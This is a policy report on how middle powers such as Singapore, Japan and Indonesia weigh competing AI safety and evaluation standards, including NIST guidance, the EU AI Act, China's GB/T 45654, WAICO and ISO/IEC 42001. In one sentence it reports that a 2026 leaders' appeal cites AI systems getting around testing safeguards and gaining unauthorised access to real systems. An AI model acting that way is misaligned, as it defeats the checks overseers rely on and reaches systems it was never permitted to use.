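# How middle powers choose between competing AI evaluation and safety standards

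## What a country chooses when it adopts an AI safety standard

An AI safety standard is a published document that sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of an AI system, how a tester should examine one, or what a system must achieve before people rely on it. International standards bodies, the European Union, the United States, China and several groupings of governments offer such documents, which overlap but differ. American and Chinese firms build most of the leading systems, so other governments write rules for technology that foreign companies designed, trained and in many cases still run from abroad. A middle power is a state in that position with a large enough market, or enough expertise or diplomatic weight, to choose whose rules to follow. "Adopting a standard" can mean anything from translating a glossary to keeping untested products out of the country, so this section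 begins with one purchase as an example.

### What a hospital must see before it buys

Indonesian hospitals already buy foreign AI. The private hospital group Siloam is bringing in software from the German firm Mindpeak and from Qure.ai to speed up breast cancer diagnosis and lung cancer screening, according to VOI's news report *Digital Transformation of Health*. The city hospital in Palangka Raya, on Borneo, is preparing to use an AI device called Airdoc, as its director announced in ANTARA's *Palangka Raya Hospital utilizes AI for disease detection*. Officials at a workshop in July 2026 were still working out who decides what the makers of such products have to prove, according to the Ministry of Health's *Ministry of Health Strengthens AI Governance to Support Healthcare Transformation* (2026). They found that the health ministry shares the job with the digital ministry, the cybersecurity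 agency, the national research agency and the home affairs ministry, and they agreed on priorities for the next 9 to 24 months.

If the ministry decides to write a rule now for a foreign program that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, its mildest option is to recommend a standard. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines a standard as a document from a recognised body that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a technical regulation, which can have the same content, is mandatory. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University report with funding from the Chinese AI company SenseTime, points out that governments make a voluntary standard mandatory whenever they cite it in legislation.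 If the ministry orders hospitals to buy only programs that meet a named foreign standard, it makes that standard part of Indonesian law, though Indonesians may have had no part in writing it. A clause in public hospitals' purchasing contracts would put similar pressure on sellers without any new law.

Trade rules influence this choice, but only to a limited extent. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* explains that the WTO agreement strongly encourages members to base their measures on international standards. The agreement's code of practice for standards bodies allows departures where an international standard would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because it protects people too little. The agreement also excludes services, so much of AI may fall outside it. A program inside an X-ray machine is plainly part of a product, but a subscription to a model hosted in another country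 looks more like a service.

Once the ministry has named its requirements, somebody has to check that products meet them. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, whether by test, inspection or audit. It classifies checks by the checker's interest in the result. A check by the maker is first-party, even if the maker pays an outside consultant to do it. A check by the hospital is second-party because the hospital will use the product, and the vocabulary also puts regulators who protect consumers in this category. A check is third-party only if the body doing it is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user. A ministry that asks only for "test results" has not specified which kind of check it wants, and sellers will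 usually send their own results.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. It defines accreditation as formal recognition that a certification body itself works to international standards. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a seller that advertises "ISO certification" was certified by another body, and the ministry needs to know which one. ISO also notes that accreditation is optional and that a certifier without it may still be reputable, but a ministry with a handful of specialists must either insist on accreditation or vet every certifier itself.

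### Six layers of agreement

The hospital's question breaks into six parts, and two governments can agree on any of them while differing over the rest.

| Layer | What the ministry must settle | What agreement on this layer alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What counts as an AI system, a high-risk use, a serious error | Whether anyone has to do anything about it |
| Management systems | How the maker must organise its handling of risk | Whether the program reads X-rays correctly |
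| Test methods | Which images to use, whose reading to compare with, how to report errors | How many errors are too many |
| Pass marks | What result is good enough | Whether each country must run its own tests |
| Acceptance of results | Whose tests and certificates count | Whether the version on sale is the one that passed |
| Access to the model | Who may examine the system, and whether the hospital can keep using it | Whether the system is any good |

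Agreeing on vocabulary is harder than it looks. Chin and colleagues give the example of NATO, whose members commit to six shared principles for military AI, including reliability and bias mitigation. But words such as "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definition, and their meaning varies between legal systems, so governments can sign the same sentence and expect it to require different conduct. Differences in vocabulary, including risk categories, can also block agreement on later steps, such as relying on each other's reviews. Singapore's device regulator, the Health Sciences Authority (HSA), and its Malaysian counterpart shorten their reviews of devices that the other has already reviewed. According to HSA's *Regulatory Reliance*, the arrangement does not cover devices that the two agencies put in different risk classes.

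At the next layer, the best-known document for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard. An auditor who applies it looks at how a company assigns responsibility, records risks and reviews its own decisions. The auditor does not test any model, so the audit does not show whether a company's X-ray reader, for example, works well.

A ministry should distinguish test methods from pass marks, which people often conflate, because countries can share a method and still set their own pass marks. Suppose two countries use the same method to test the same tuberculosis screening software, and find that it flags 90 of every 100 people who have the disease and, wrongly, 30 of every 100 who do not. Each country then screens 10,000 people. In the first, where 1 in 100 of those screened has tuberculosis, the software finds 90 cases and raises 2,970 false alarms, or 33 per case. In the second, where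 5 in 100 have it, the software finds 450 cases and raises 2,850 false alarms, or just over six per case. Every false alarm uses a laboratory test and a frightened patient's time. The second country could therefore reasonably buy software that the first turns down, without either misreading the evidence.

Evaluation methods also become outdated as products change. In *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How*, the Singaporean minister Tan (2026) told a health conference in August that a professional can review an AI-drafted note before anything happens, but an AI system that acts on its own leaves no such pause. He wanted assurance to move from outputs to actions, and asked whether staff could reconstruct what a system had done and stop it quickly. Staff need logs and an off switch to do this, and a score on a fixed set of X-rays doesn't show whether they have them.

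That makes access a separate layer, and a government can lose it at short notice. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how a US export-control directive in June 2026 required the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. If an Indonesian hospital had been running an assistant built on either model, the assistant would have stopped working even though its certificates were still valid.

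No rule obliges a country to take all six layers from one place. Singapore's regime for medical devices shows the mixture at work, and Low (2025), in *Initiatives to Accelerate Medical Devices Access*, a presentation by an official of the HSA, sets out the ingredients:

- Four risk classes, from the framework of the Global Harmonization Task Force, a former grouping of regulators, and in line with a directive of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN.
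- A choice of two formats for the application, one from an international forum of device regulators and the other from ASEAN.
- Proof of sound management in the form of an ISO 13485 certificate, which covers quality management at device makers, or a certificate from an international audit programme.
- Prior approvals from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan or the United States, which shorten Singapore's review from between 160 and 310 working days to between 100 and 220.

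The decision to register the device stays with Singapore.

Singapore was less free to mix standards than it seems, though, because the five authorities whose approvals it trusts are the founding members of the task force that drew up its risk classes. Since it already used their categories, it could accept their decisions with little extra work, and it would have had more trouble with a regulator that sorts devices differently. A ministry that takes its AI terms from one power and hopes to rely on another's test results should expect extra work matching the two. The device rules also offer little guidance on access to AI, since a scanner that a hospital has bought generally keeps working whatever its maker's government does next.

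### Why a phone network is a poor guide to a safety test

Much of what governments know about competing standards comes from telecommunications, where the standards at issue are mostly compatibility standards, which let products work together. A phone built to the wrong one cannot join the network, so its owner notices within a minute and the maker has every reason to fix the fault before selling another. Safety standards have no such built-in check. An untested program for reading X-rays runs as smoothly on a hospital's computers as one that passed testing, and a patient whose tuberculosis it misses may learn of the error months later or never.

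Chin and colleagues come close to this distinction when they divide the work of technical standards into interconnection, technical and transactional, and "externalities", the effects that fall on people outside the sale. The two jobs give governments different reasons to agree. With a phone standard, each country that joins adds people to call and customers for the equipment, which makes the standard more attractive to the next country. A patient in Jakarta gains almost nothing directly when Brazil uses the same pass mark, but may get the product sooner because the seller can test once instead of twice. Singapore's shorter reviews are a measure of that benefit. It is worth having, but a country can get it without a common standard by accepting foreign test results under its own rules.

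Two other lessons from telecoms apply less well to AI safety standards. Adoption means less, because a country can endorse an AI safety standard without any company changing what it does, whereas adopting a mobile standard involves building a network. Lock-in, where switching costs more than the better alternative would return, should also be weaker. A country can change a pass mark by issuing a new document, although auditors and laboratories trained on the old method will resist, while replacing its mobile masts takes years and a great deal of money.

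The comparison does hold for the parts of AI that have to connect. Chatham House, the London research institute, warns that buyers can become locked in to one supplier without noticing, as they come to depend on its proprietary programming interfaces and data formats. A hospital whose records can be read only by one company's software is stuck with that company, much as a phone operator is stuck with the wrong equipment. The hospital's ministry can change the safety rules every year without making it any easier for the hospital to switch.

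### Which countries count as middle powers

Definitions of "middle power" differ. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, applies the term to countries that host their own AI firms but none comparable to the American or Chinese leaders. It names the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore, treats the European Union as a separate actor, and describes the group as not fully homogeneous. Brookings, in Washington, puts Europe at the centre along with Japan and South Korea, because it focuses on which countries have factories, robots and semiconductors to bargain with. Chatham House defines middle powers more by ambition, as countries that fall short of hegemony and refuse to capitulate.

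Neither CERRE's short list nor Brookings' includes Indonesia. Both lists favour countries that can supply AI or its components. That focus is sensible for a study of industrial policy but too narrow for a study of standards, because a country can shape what sellers do by being a market they want. Indonesia is the world's fourth most populous country, and a company that wants to sell to its hospitals will have to satisfy its ministry.

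Singapore, Japan and Indonesia are useful to compare because they face the same decision in different circumstances. Singapore is a small trading hub with few patients of its own and a strong regulator. Low presents approval there as a gateway to an ASEAN market of more than 660 million people, but this only works if neighbouring countries accept Singapore's results. Japan is a large economy and a military ally of the United States, and its device approvals are among the five that Singapore relies on. Even so, Chatham House places Japan with Singapore among the countries suited to hedging, which means keeping working ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. It says hedging takes money and deep technical expertise, because someone has to make American, European and Chinese components work together. Indonesia is a non-aligned developing country with a large market, and the July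 workshop suggests that it is still building the expertise.

All three countries are Asian and free to set their own rules. They are a weaker guide to what European Union members can do, because the EU has already made many of these choices for them, or to what small, poor countries can do, because sellers would lose little by leaving their markets.

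## The AI standards and bodies on offer in late 2026

Most of the AI safety documents a government could adopt in December 2026 cover how a company manages risk. Fewer explain how to test a system, and among the main ones only a Chinese standard sets numerical thresholds for passing. A health ministry choosing an X-ray program could therefore adopt several of the risk-management documents and still have to decide for itself how many missed cases are too many.

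### American guidance and American products

The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST released in January 2023 after several public drafts. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital group that followed it would name the person responsible for its X-ray program, write down which patients the program is for, track its errors and decide what to do about them. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework. It adapts the framework to particular uses through supplements called profiles, and it issued one for generative AI in July 2024 and proposed another for critical infrastructure in April 2026. NIST also offers translations and a crosswalk, a table that matches the framework's provisions with those of other documents, which make the framework easy for other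 countries to adopt.

The version a borrower cites matters because NIST is revising the framework. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including removing the framework's references to misinformation and to diversity and equity. If a ministry's purchasing rules cite "the NIST framework" without a date, Washington's edits could change those rules. The plan also calls for NIST to test Chinese frontier models for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

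NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works on test methods. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). By February 2026 CAISI had published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and marks the answers. In August NIST published a broader draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the framework sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on a single test for everyone.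 Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

That flexibility would let a health ministry design a trial around its own patients and clinics, which no foreign benchmark will be tailored to. But two ministries could both follow the draft correctly and get results that nobody can compare.

The United States is also promoting its AI products abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The government supports the packages it selects, for example by helping with financing. The programme is not a standard and places no requirements on foreign regulators, but a country that buys a whole package will tend to get the suppliers' choices about testing and security with it, unless its contract specifies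 otherwise.

### Europe's law and its missing standards

The European Union's main offer is a law, the AI Act. According to the law firm Cooley, it applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts an AI system on the EU market or whose system's output people use there. An Indonesian or Singaporean firm that sells AI systems to European hospitals has to comply whatever its own government decides. The Act places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The Act also makes a conformity assessment carried out in one member state valid in all of them.

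The Act states broad duties and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised" standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard, reviews the finished text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that citation gives the standard a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming a company following it has met the matching legal duty. Following the standard is voluntary. CEN and CENELEC are European organisations, so Indonesia, Japan and Singapore have no vote in this process.

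The standards are badly late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, traces the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one, which the briefing puts in August 2025 and a Council of the EU timetable puts in August 2026. To save time, the two bodies decided in 2025 to let drafts that pass their public enquiry skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. Under it, drafters deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so the first version can contain faults that reviewers have already spotted. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards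 for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman pressed the Commission on how openly the standards are being developed.

By then one standard, EN 18286, had been completed. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "this standard changes everything", which overstates its effect. EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management, covering governance, control over the system's life cycle and documentation. It gives companies a clear route to meeting Article 17 of the Act, but a hospital cannot learn from it how often an X-ray program is wrong. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still in development.

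The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, responded to the gap by postponing the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, including medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A government that copied the Act today and enforced it at once would require proof of compliance that the EU won't demand for at least another year, and most of the standards companies would need to supply it don't exist yet.

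The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Gemini, are further along. Providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models. A code of practice fills the gap, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models, and the Commission tells their providers that they can rely on it to comply. Signing is optional, and companies may prove compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European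 Parliament's briefing adds that only a harmonised standard carries the presumption of conformity, so the code is a practical tool that does not give signatories that legal protection.

The Commission has begun to use its powers, mostly by asking questions. Its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also reports an open letter from three civil society groups, who object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims,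 including figures on computing power and evaluation results. The objection is fair, since a legal right to examine a model is of little use without people who can do it. It applies even more to a smaller country that copies the Act, because that country would need both the examiners and a market that the provider would be very reluctant to lose.

### China's question bank

China's nearest equivalent to NIST's framework is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued it in September 2024 and published a second version a year later. The framework is voluntary. It sorts risks into those that come from the technology itself and those that arise in use, and pairs them with technical and organisational measures. A ministry could use it alongside the American framework as a checklist.

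TC260's rules for generative AI services are more unusual because they set pass marks. The committee published its basic security requirements in 2024, and China turned them into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text requires providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and to draw at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. GB/T standards are recommended, not compulsory, but companies that want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public need to satisfy regulators who work from this one. Some other Chinese AI standards are compulsory, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025.

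Another country could easily borrow the test's design. Random draws from a large question bank make it harder to rehearse the answers, and the two refusal rates catch both models that answer harmful questions and models that refuse harmless ones. The content would be harder to borrow, because TC260's list of risks opens with violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power, so a score of 90% partly measures political compliance. China's rules on generative AI also cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a buyer in Jakarta can't assume that the version sold there was ever tested.

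### WAICO and its one clause on standards

China has also set up an organisation that other governments can join, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that keeps a standards expert in China, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. No member of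 the G7 or the EU is on the list.

The WAICO agreement takes effect after three countries ratify it, so signing is only the first step. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law who reviewed the text article by article, worries about that low threshold. WAICO could start work with three members and stay small if other countries are slow to ratify.

The agreement creates a Council of all members, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of its members and aims for consensus, but if that proves impossible, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With all 37 countries as full members, a meeting of 25 could pass a decision with 17 votes. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-members as observers, which would let a country such as Japan or Singapore follow the work without joining. Members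 pay dues on a scale modelled on that of the Universal Postal Union. With the Council's approval, WAICO may also take money from companies and individuals, provided this does not distort its aims. A ministry that relied on WAICO's advice about products would want to know which sellers had contributed.

The WAICO agreement mentions technical standards in one clause. Article 3 gives WAICO the functions of promoting interoperability and working to "align and coordinate" AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. In Magliveras's account, the agreement contains no procedure for drafting a standard, no duty to adopt one and no arrangement for accepting another member's test results. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding principles without a new treaty. That is possible, but the Council would first have to agree that its principles bind members, and signing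 the agreement has not committed members to that.

SESEC describes three work priorities for WAICO: building developing countries' AI capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. Standards are not among them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards. If countries do adopt Chinese-led standards this way, it will probably be through the first two priorities. Engineers who train on Chinese test tools are likely to keep using them, and a hospital that finds its software through WAICO's platform will receive whatever documentation Chinese suppliers normally provide.

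### The committees that rivals share

American, Chinese and European experts work on the same texts in SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define which of its AI activities the management system covers and to assess their effects on people. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may omit some if it justifies doing so. Independent certifiers can audit a company against the standard, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

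A buyer should read the scope on a 42001 certificate first, because a company can hold a valid certificate that covers its customer-service chatbot but not the X-ray program it is trying to sell. The certificate also does not carry the EU's presumption of conformity, which is one reason Europe developed EN 18286.

SC 42 also wrote less famous documents that would help the hospital more. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms. ISO/IEC TS 4213 explains how to measure the performance of programs that sort cases into classes, such as "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis", and the newer 42119 series covers testing AI systems more generally. A ministry that required sellers to report their products' errors according to TS 4213 could compare two X-ray readers fairly, provided both ran on the same images.

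ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, promised at a summit in Seoul to cooperate on AI, according to ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*. The standards bodies of five middle powers (South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada) signed a pact in June 2026 to work together on "pre-standardization", the groundwork on concepts and test methods that comes before formal drafting, according to The Korea Times (2026). This is a sensible use of their effort, because whoever brings the first workable draft to a committee usually shapes the final version.

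Government testers work together through a network that ten members founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, attributes the new name to a new focus on the science of evaluation. In the United States, NIST was blunter, writing that CAISI takes part to promote practices that reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". That purpose is awkward for Kenya, which has signed the WAICO agreement.

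The members published eight points of consensus in February 2026. Evaluators should decide a test's purpose before designing it, and report their methods so that others can repeat it. They should choose whether to measure a model's best or everyday performance, check the results for faults, and state their uncertainty. They should also test in different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently across them. A ministry in Jakarta could apply this immediately by asking a supplier for test results in Indonesian.

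But two laboratories could follow all eight points and still ask different questions, so the consensus does not make their scores comparable. The members also left some difficult issues open, including how much to publish without helping people misuse a model, and how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it. Hospitals need an answer to the second because they buy complete systems. Britain, which coordinated the Network in 2026, promised more detailed guidance by the end of the year. The Network has also run joint tests, but members do not have to accept each other's results.

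The G7's Hiroshima process uses publicity to influence companies. The G7 began it in 2023 under Japan's presidency and that October agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven actions that include testing before and after release. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The OECD publishes these first-party statements without checking them. A ministry can read the reports for free and, if a supplier has not filed one, ask why.

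### Two statements from the autumn of 2026

On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders published a joint appeal on the most capable AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. Other leaders can still add their names.

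The Call asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

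The Call's request to companies uses the word "mandatory", but a company can only promise to test its models. Making testing compulsory takes a government, and the Call does not commit any signatory to pass such a law. It also does not name a test, a threshold or a date. Its most useful line for a country like Indonesia may be the one on access to trusted evaluation in all regions, because it treats the shortage of testers as a problem for everyone.

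The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine government signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers are absent from the list.

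The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to use shared technical standards and test methods, and to focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks and stress-test results. The declaration gives the International Network a role in making results more comparable and accessible. If the signatories do all this, a ministry with no laboratory of its own could look up a model's results and compare them with those of rival models.

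The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Hospitals would have to plan for an emergency shutdown, which would leave them in the same position as Anthropic's customers after June's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The declaration's commitments are weaker on outside scrutiny. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves them much room to refuse. Signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each country keeps the right to pick its own standards, and two countries could honour the declaration while requiring different things. The declaration sets no deadline for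 the common framework and no penalty for ignoring it.

Sorted by layer, these offers overlap heavily on management and leave the acceptance of results almost untouched outside the EU.

| Item | Layers covered | Binding force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Vocabulary, management | Voluntary; under revision |
| CAISI and NIST evaluation guidance | Test methods | Voluntary; drafts |
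| American AI exports programme | None directly; supplies products | Only through contracts |
| EU AI Act | Vocabulary, management, acceptance of results within the EU, access for the Commission | Law for anyone selling into the EU; high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| EN 18286 | Management | Voluntary, with presumption of conformity since October 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Management, some testing | Voluntary; a practical route to meeting the Act's duties |
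| TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework | Vocabulary, management | Voluntary |
| GB/T 45654 | Management, test methods, pass marks | Recommended, but regulators apply it to public services in mainland China |
| WAICO | None yet; may align technical standards | Treaty for countries that ratify it; no duty to adopt a standard |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
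| SC 42's vocabulary and testing standards | Vocabulary, test methods | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| International Network | Test methods | None |
| Hiroshima process and OECD reporting | Management | Voluntary; the OECD publishes companies' answers |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Asks for test methods and access | Political appeal |
| Paris Declaration | Promises test methods and some access | Political commitment |

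## Working out when it pays to match other countries

With so many standards on offer, a ministry may find that the one that suits its country best is not the one its trading partners use. Whether it should match them depends on how much matching is worth. Economists and political scientists have studied that question for decades, mostly in telephones, computers and broadcasting, and a ministry can use their work to make a rough estimate before it commits itself. The histories of mobile phones and the early internet show how governments fared when they faced the same choice with money at stake.

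### Two countries, each with a favourite

Economists describe the situation as a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what the other does. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) sets out the simplest version, in which two players choose between two technologies and each prefers a different one. Both do better if they use the same technology, but the player whose favourite is chosen gains more.

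Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each get a benefit of 4 if they keep their own standards and 6 if they share one, plus 2 more for the country whose standard they share. If both use the first country's standard, the first gets 8 and the second gets 6. The second would prefer that both use its standard, but it will not switch back alone because its benefit would fall to 4. The same reasoning applies if both use the second country's standard. There are therefore two stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the countries will reach.

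The larger the extra 2, the harder each side pushes for its favourite and the longer agreement takes. If it were close to zero, Farrell and Simcoe explain, almost any method of agreeing would work, including a single meeting. The extra usually comes from an installed base (equipment and habits that are expensive to replace), a head start in making products, or patents on the technology in the standard. Governments have an installed base too. A country that has trained its auditors on one set of AI rules and written those rules into hospital contracts will want other countries to adopt them.

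Farrell and Simcoe find in theoretical work that formal committees reach a common standard more often than open competition in the market, but take longer. Europe's late AI standards illustrate the delay that committees can cause.

### Power, and turning up early

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that power usually determines the outcome. He thought states negotiating over communications were mostly disagreeing about which of several mutually beneficial deals to take, rather than failing to find one. They were choosing a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where one side can gain only if another loses, and the choice depended on their interests and relative power.

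Krasner's cases also show when weaker states get a say. States created no international regime for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing other countries from satellites), where power was lopsided and governments disagreed on basic principles. They did create regimes for telecommunications and for dividing up the radio spectrum, where no state could settle the matter alone, and they changed the rules as power shifted. A state with strong transmitters can broadcast over a border without its neighbour's consent, but it cannot stop the neighbour from ruining the signal by transmitting on the same frequency, so it needs the neighbour's cooperation. A middle power choosing AI standards can withhold access to its market, which gives Indonesia considerable leverage but a country of two million people much less.

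Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, found that power explains less than Krasner's argument suggests. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed standards managers and technical experts at companies in five industries, including medical devices, in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain, and collected 1,385 responses. Of the European respondents, 93% wanted standards developed "first and foremost" at the international level, against 52% of the Americans. American companies also found more often than European ones that the first draft of a new international standard differed from what they already did. If power decided, companies on both sides should have been about equally happy with international standards, because the United States and Europe were about equally powerful.

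Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how the two sides are organised at home. A European country usually has one national standards body, structured much like ISO, which hears of new projects early and arrives with a single position. The United States has several hundred bodies that compete with one another and offer news of upcoming projects as a benefit to paying members. Early involvement matters because ISO and IEC committees settle a standard's scope first and do not normally reopen it. When Büthe and Mattli asked companies on both sides of the Atlantic why they had managed to change a draft, the companies rated being involved, and being involved early, far above any other reason.

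The survey covered companies in rich countries, so it is weak evidence about Indonesia. It also relied on managers' opinions of why they succeeded, and people like to credit their own effort. But Spain and Sweden are not great powers, and their companies benefited from a system that rewards preparation. Büthe and Mattli also show that large countries can have influence by adopting standards, even without committee work. Developing countries such as India and Brazil increasingly base their regulations on international standards, which in effect forces American manufacturers to comply or lose those markets.

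Krasner's argument and the survey fit together reasonably well. Power limits which standards could be adopted, and participation shapes the details of the one that is adopted. A middle power should expect to get a common standard more often than its preferred one.

### Why each choice affects the next

The games so far have two players who each move once. In practice countries choose one after another, and early choices affect later ones. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) surveys the economics of network effects. A product has direct network effects if each user gains when others join, as with telephones. It has indirect network effects if more users attract more suppliers of products used with it, such as software for a computer. In either case people want to join the network they expect to win, so that network tends to win. Economists call this tipping. Early adopters'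 tastes therefore affect the outcome more than later adopters' do, which Klemperer calls "excess early power".

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built a simple model of how one of two competing technologies takes over a market. Two equally numerous kinds of buyer arrive in random order, and each buyer chooses one technology. The payoff from a technology is a fixed amount that depends on the buyer's taste, plus a further amount for every earlier buyer who chose it. At first each kind buys its favourite. Eventually a run of similar buyers gives one technology a lead big enough to outweigh the other kind's taste, and everybody buys the leader from then on. An observer who knew every buyer's tastes, but not the order of arrival, could not say in advance which technology would win, and the winner need not be the better one. Arthur's buyers consider only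 earlier choices, so his model leaves out expectations about the future, which a government can hardly ignore.

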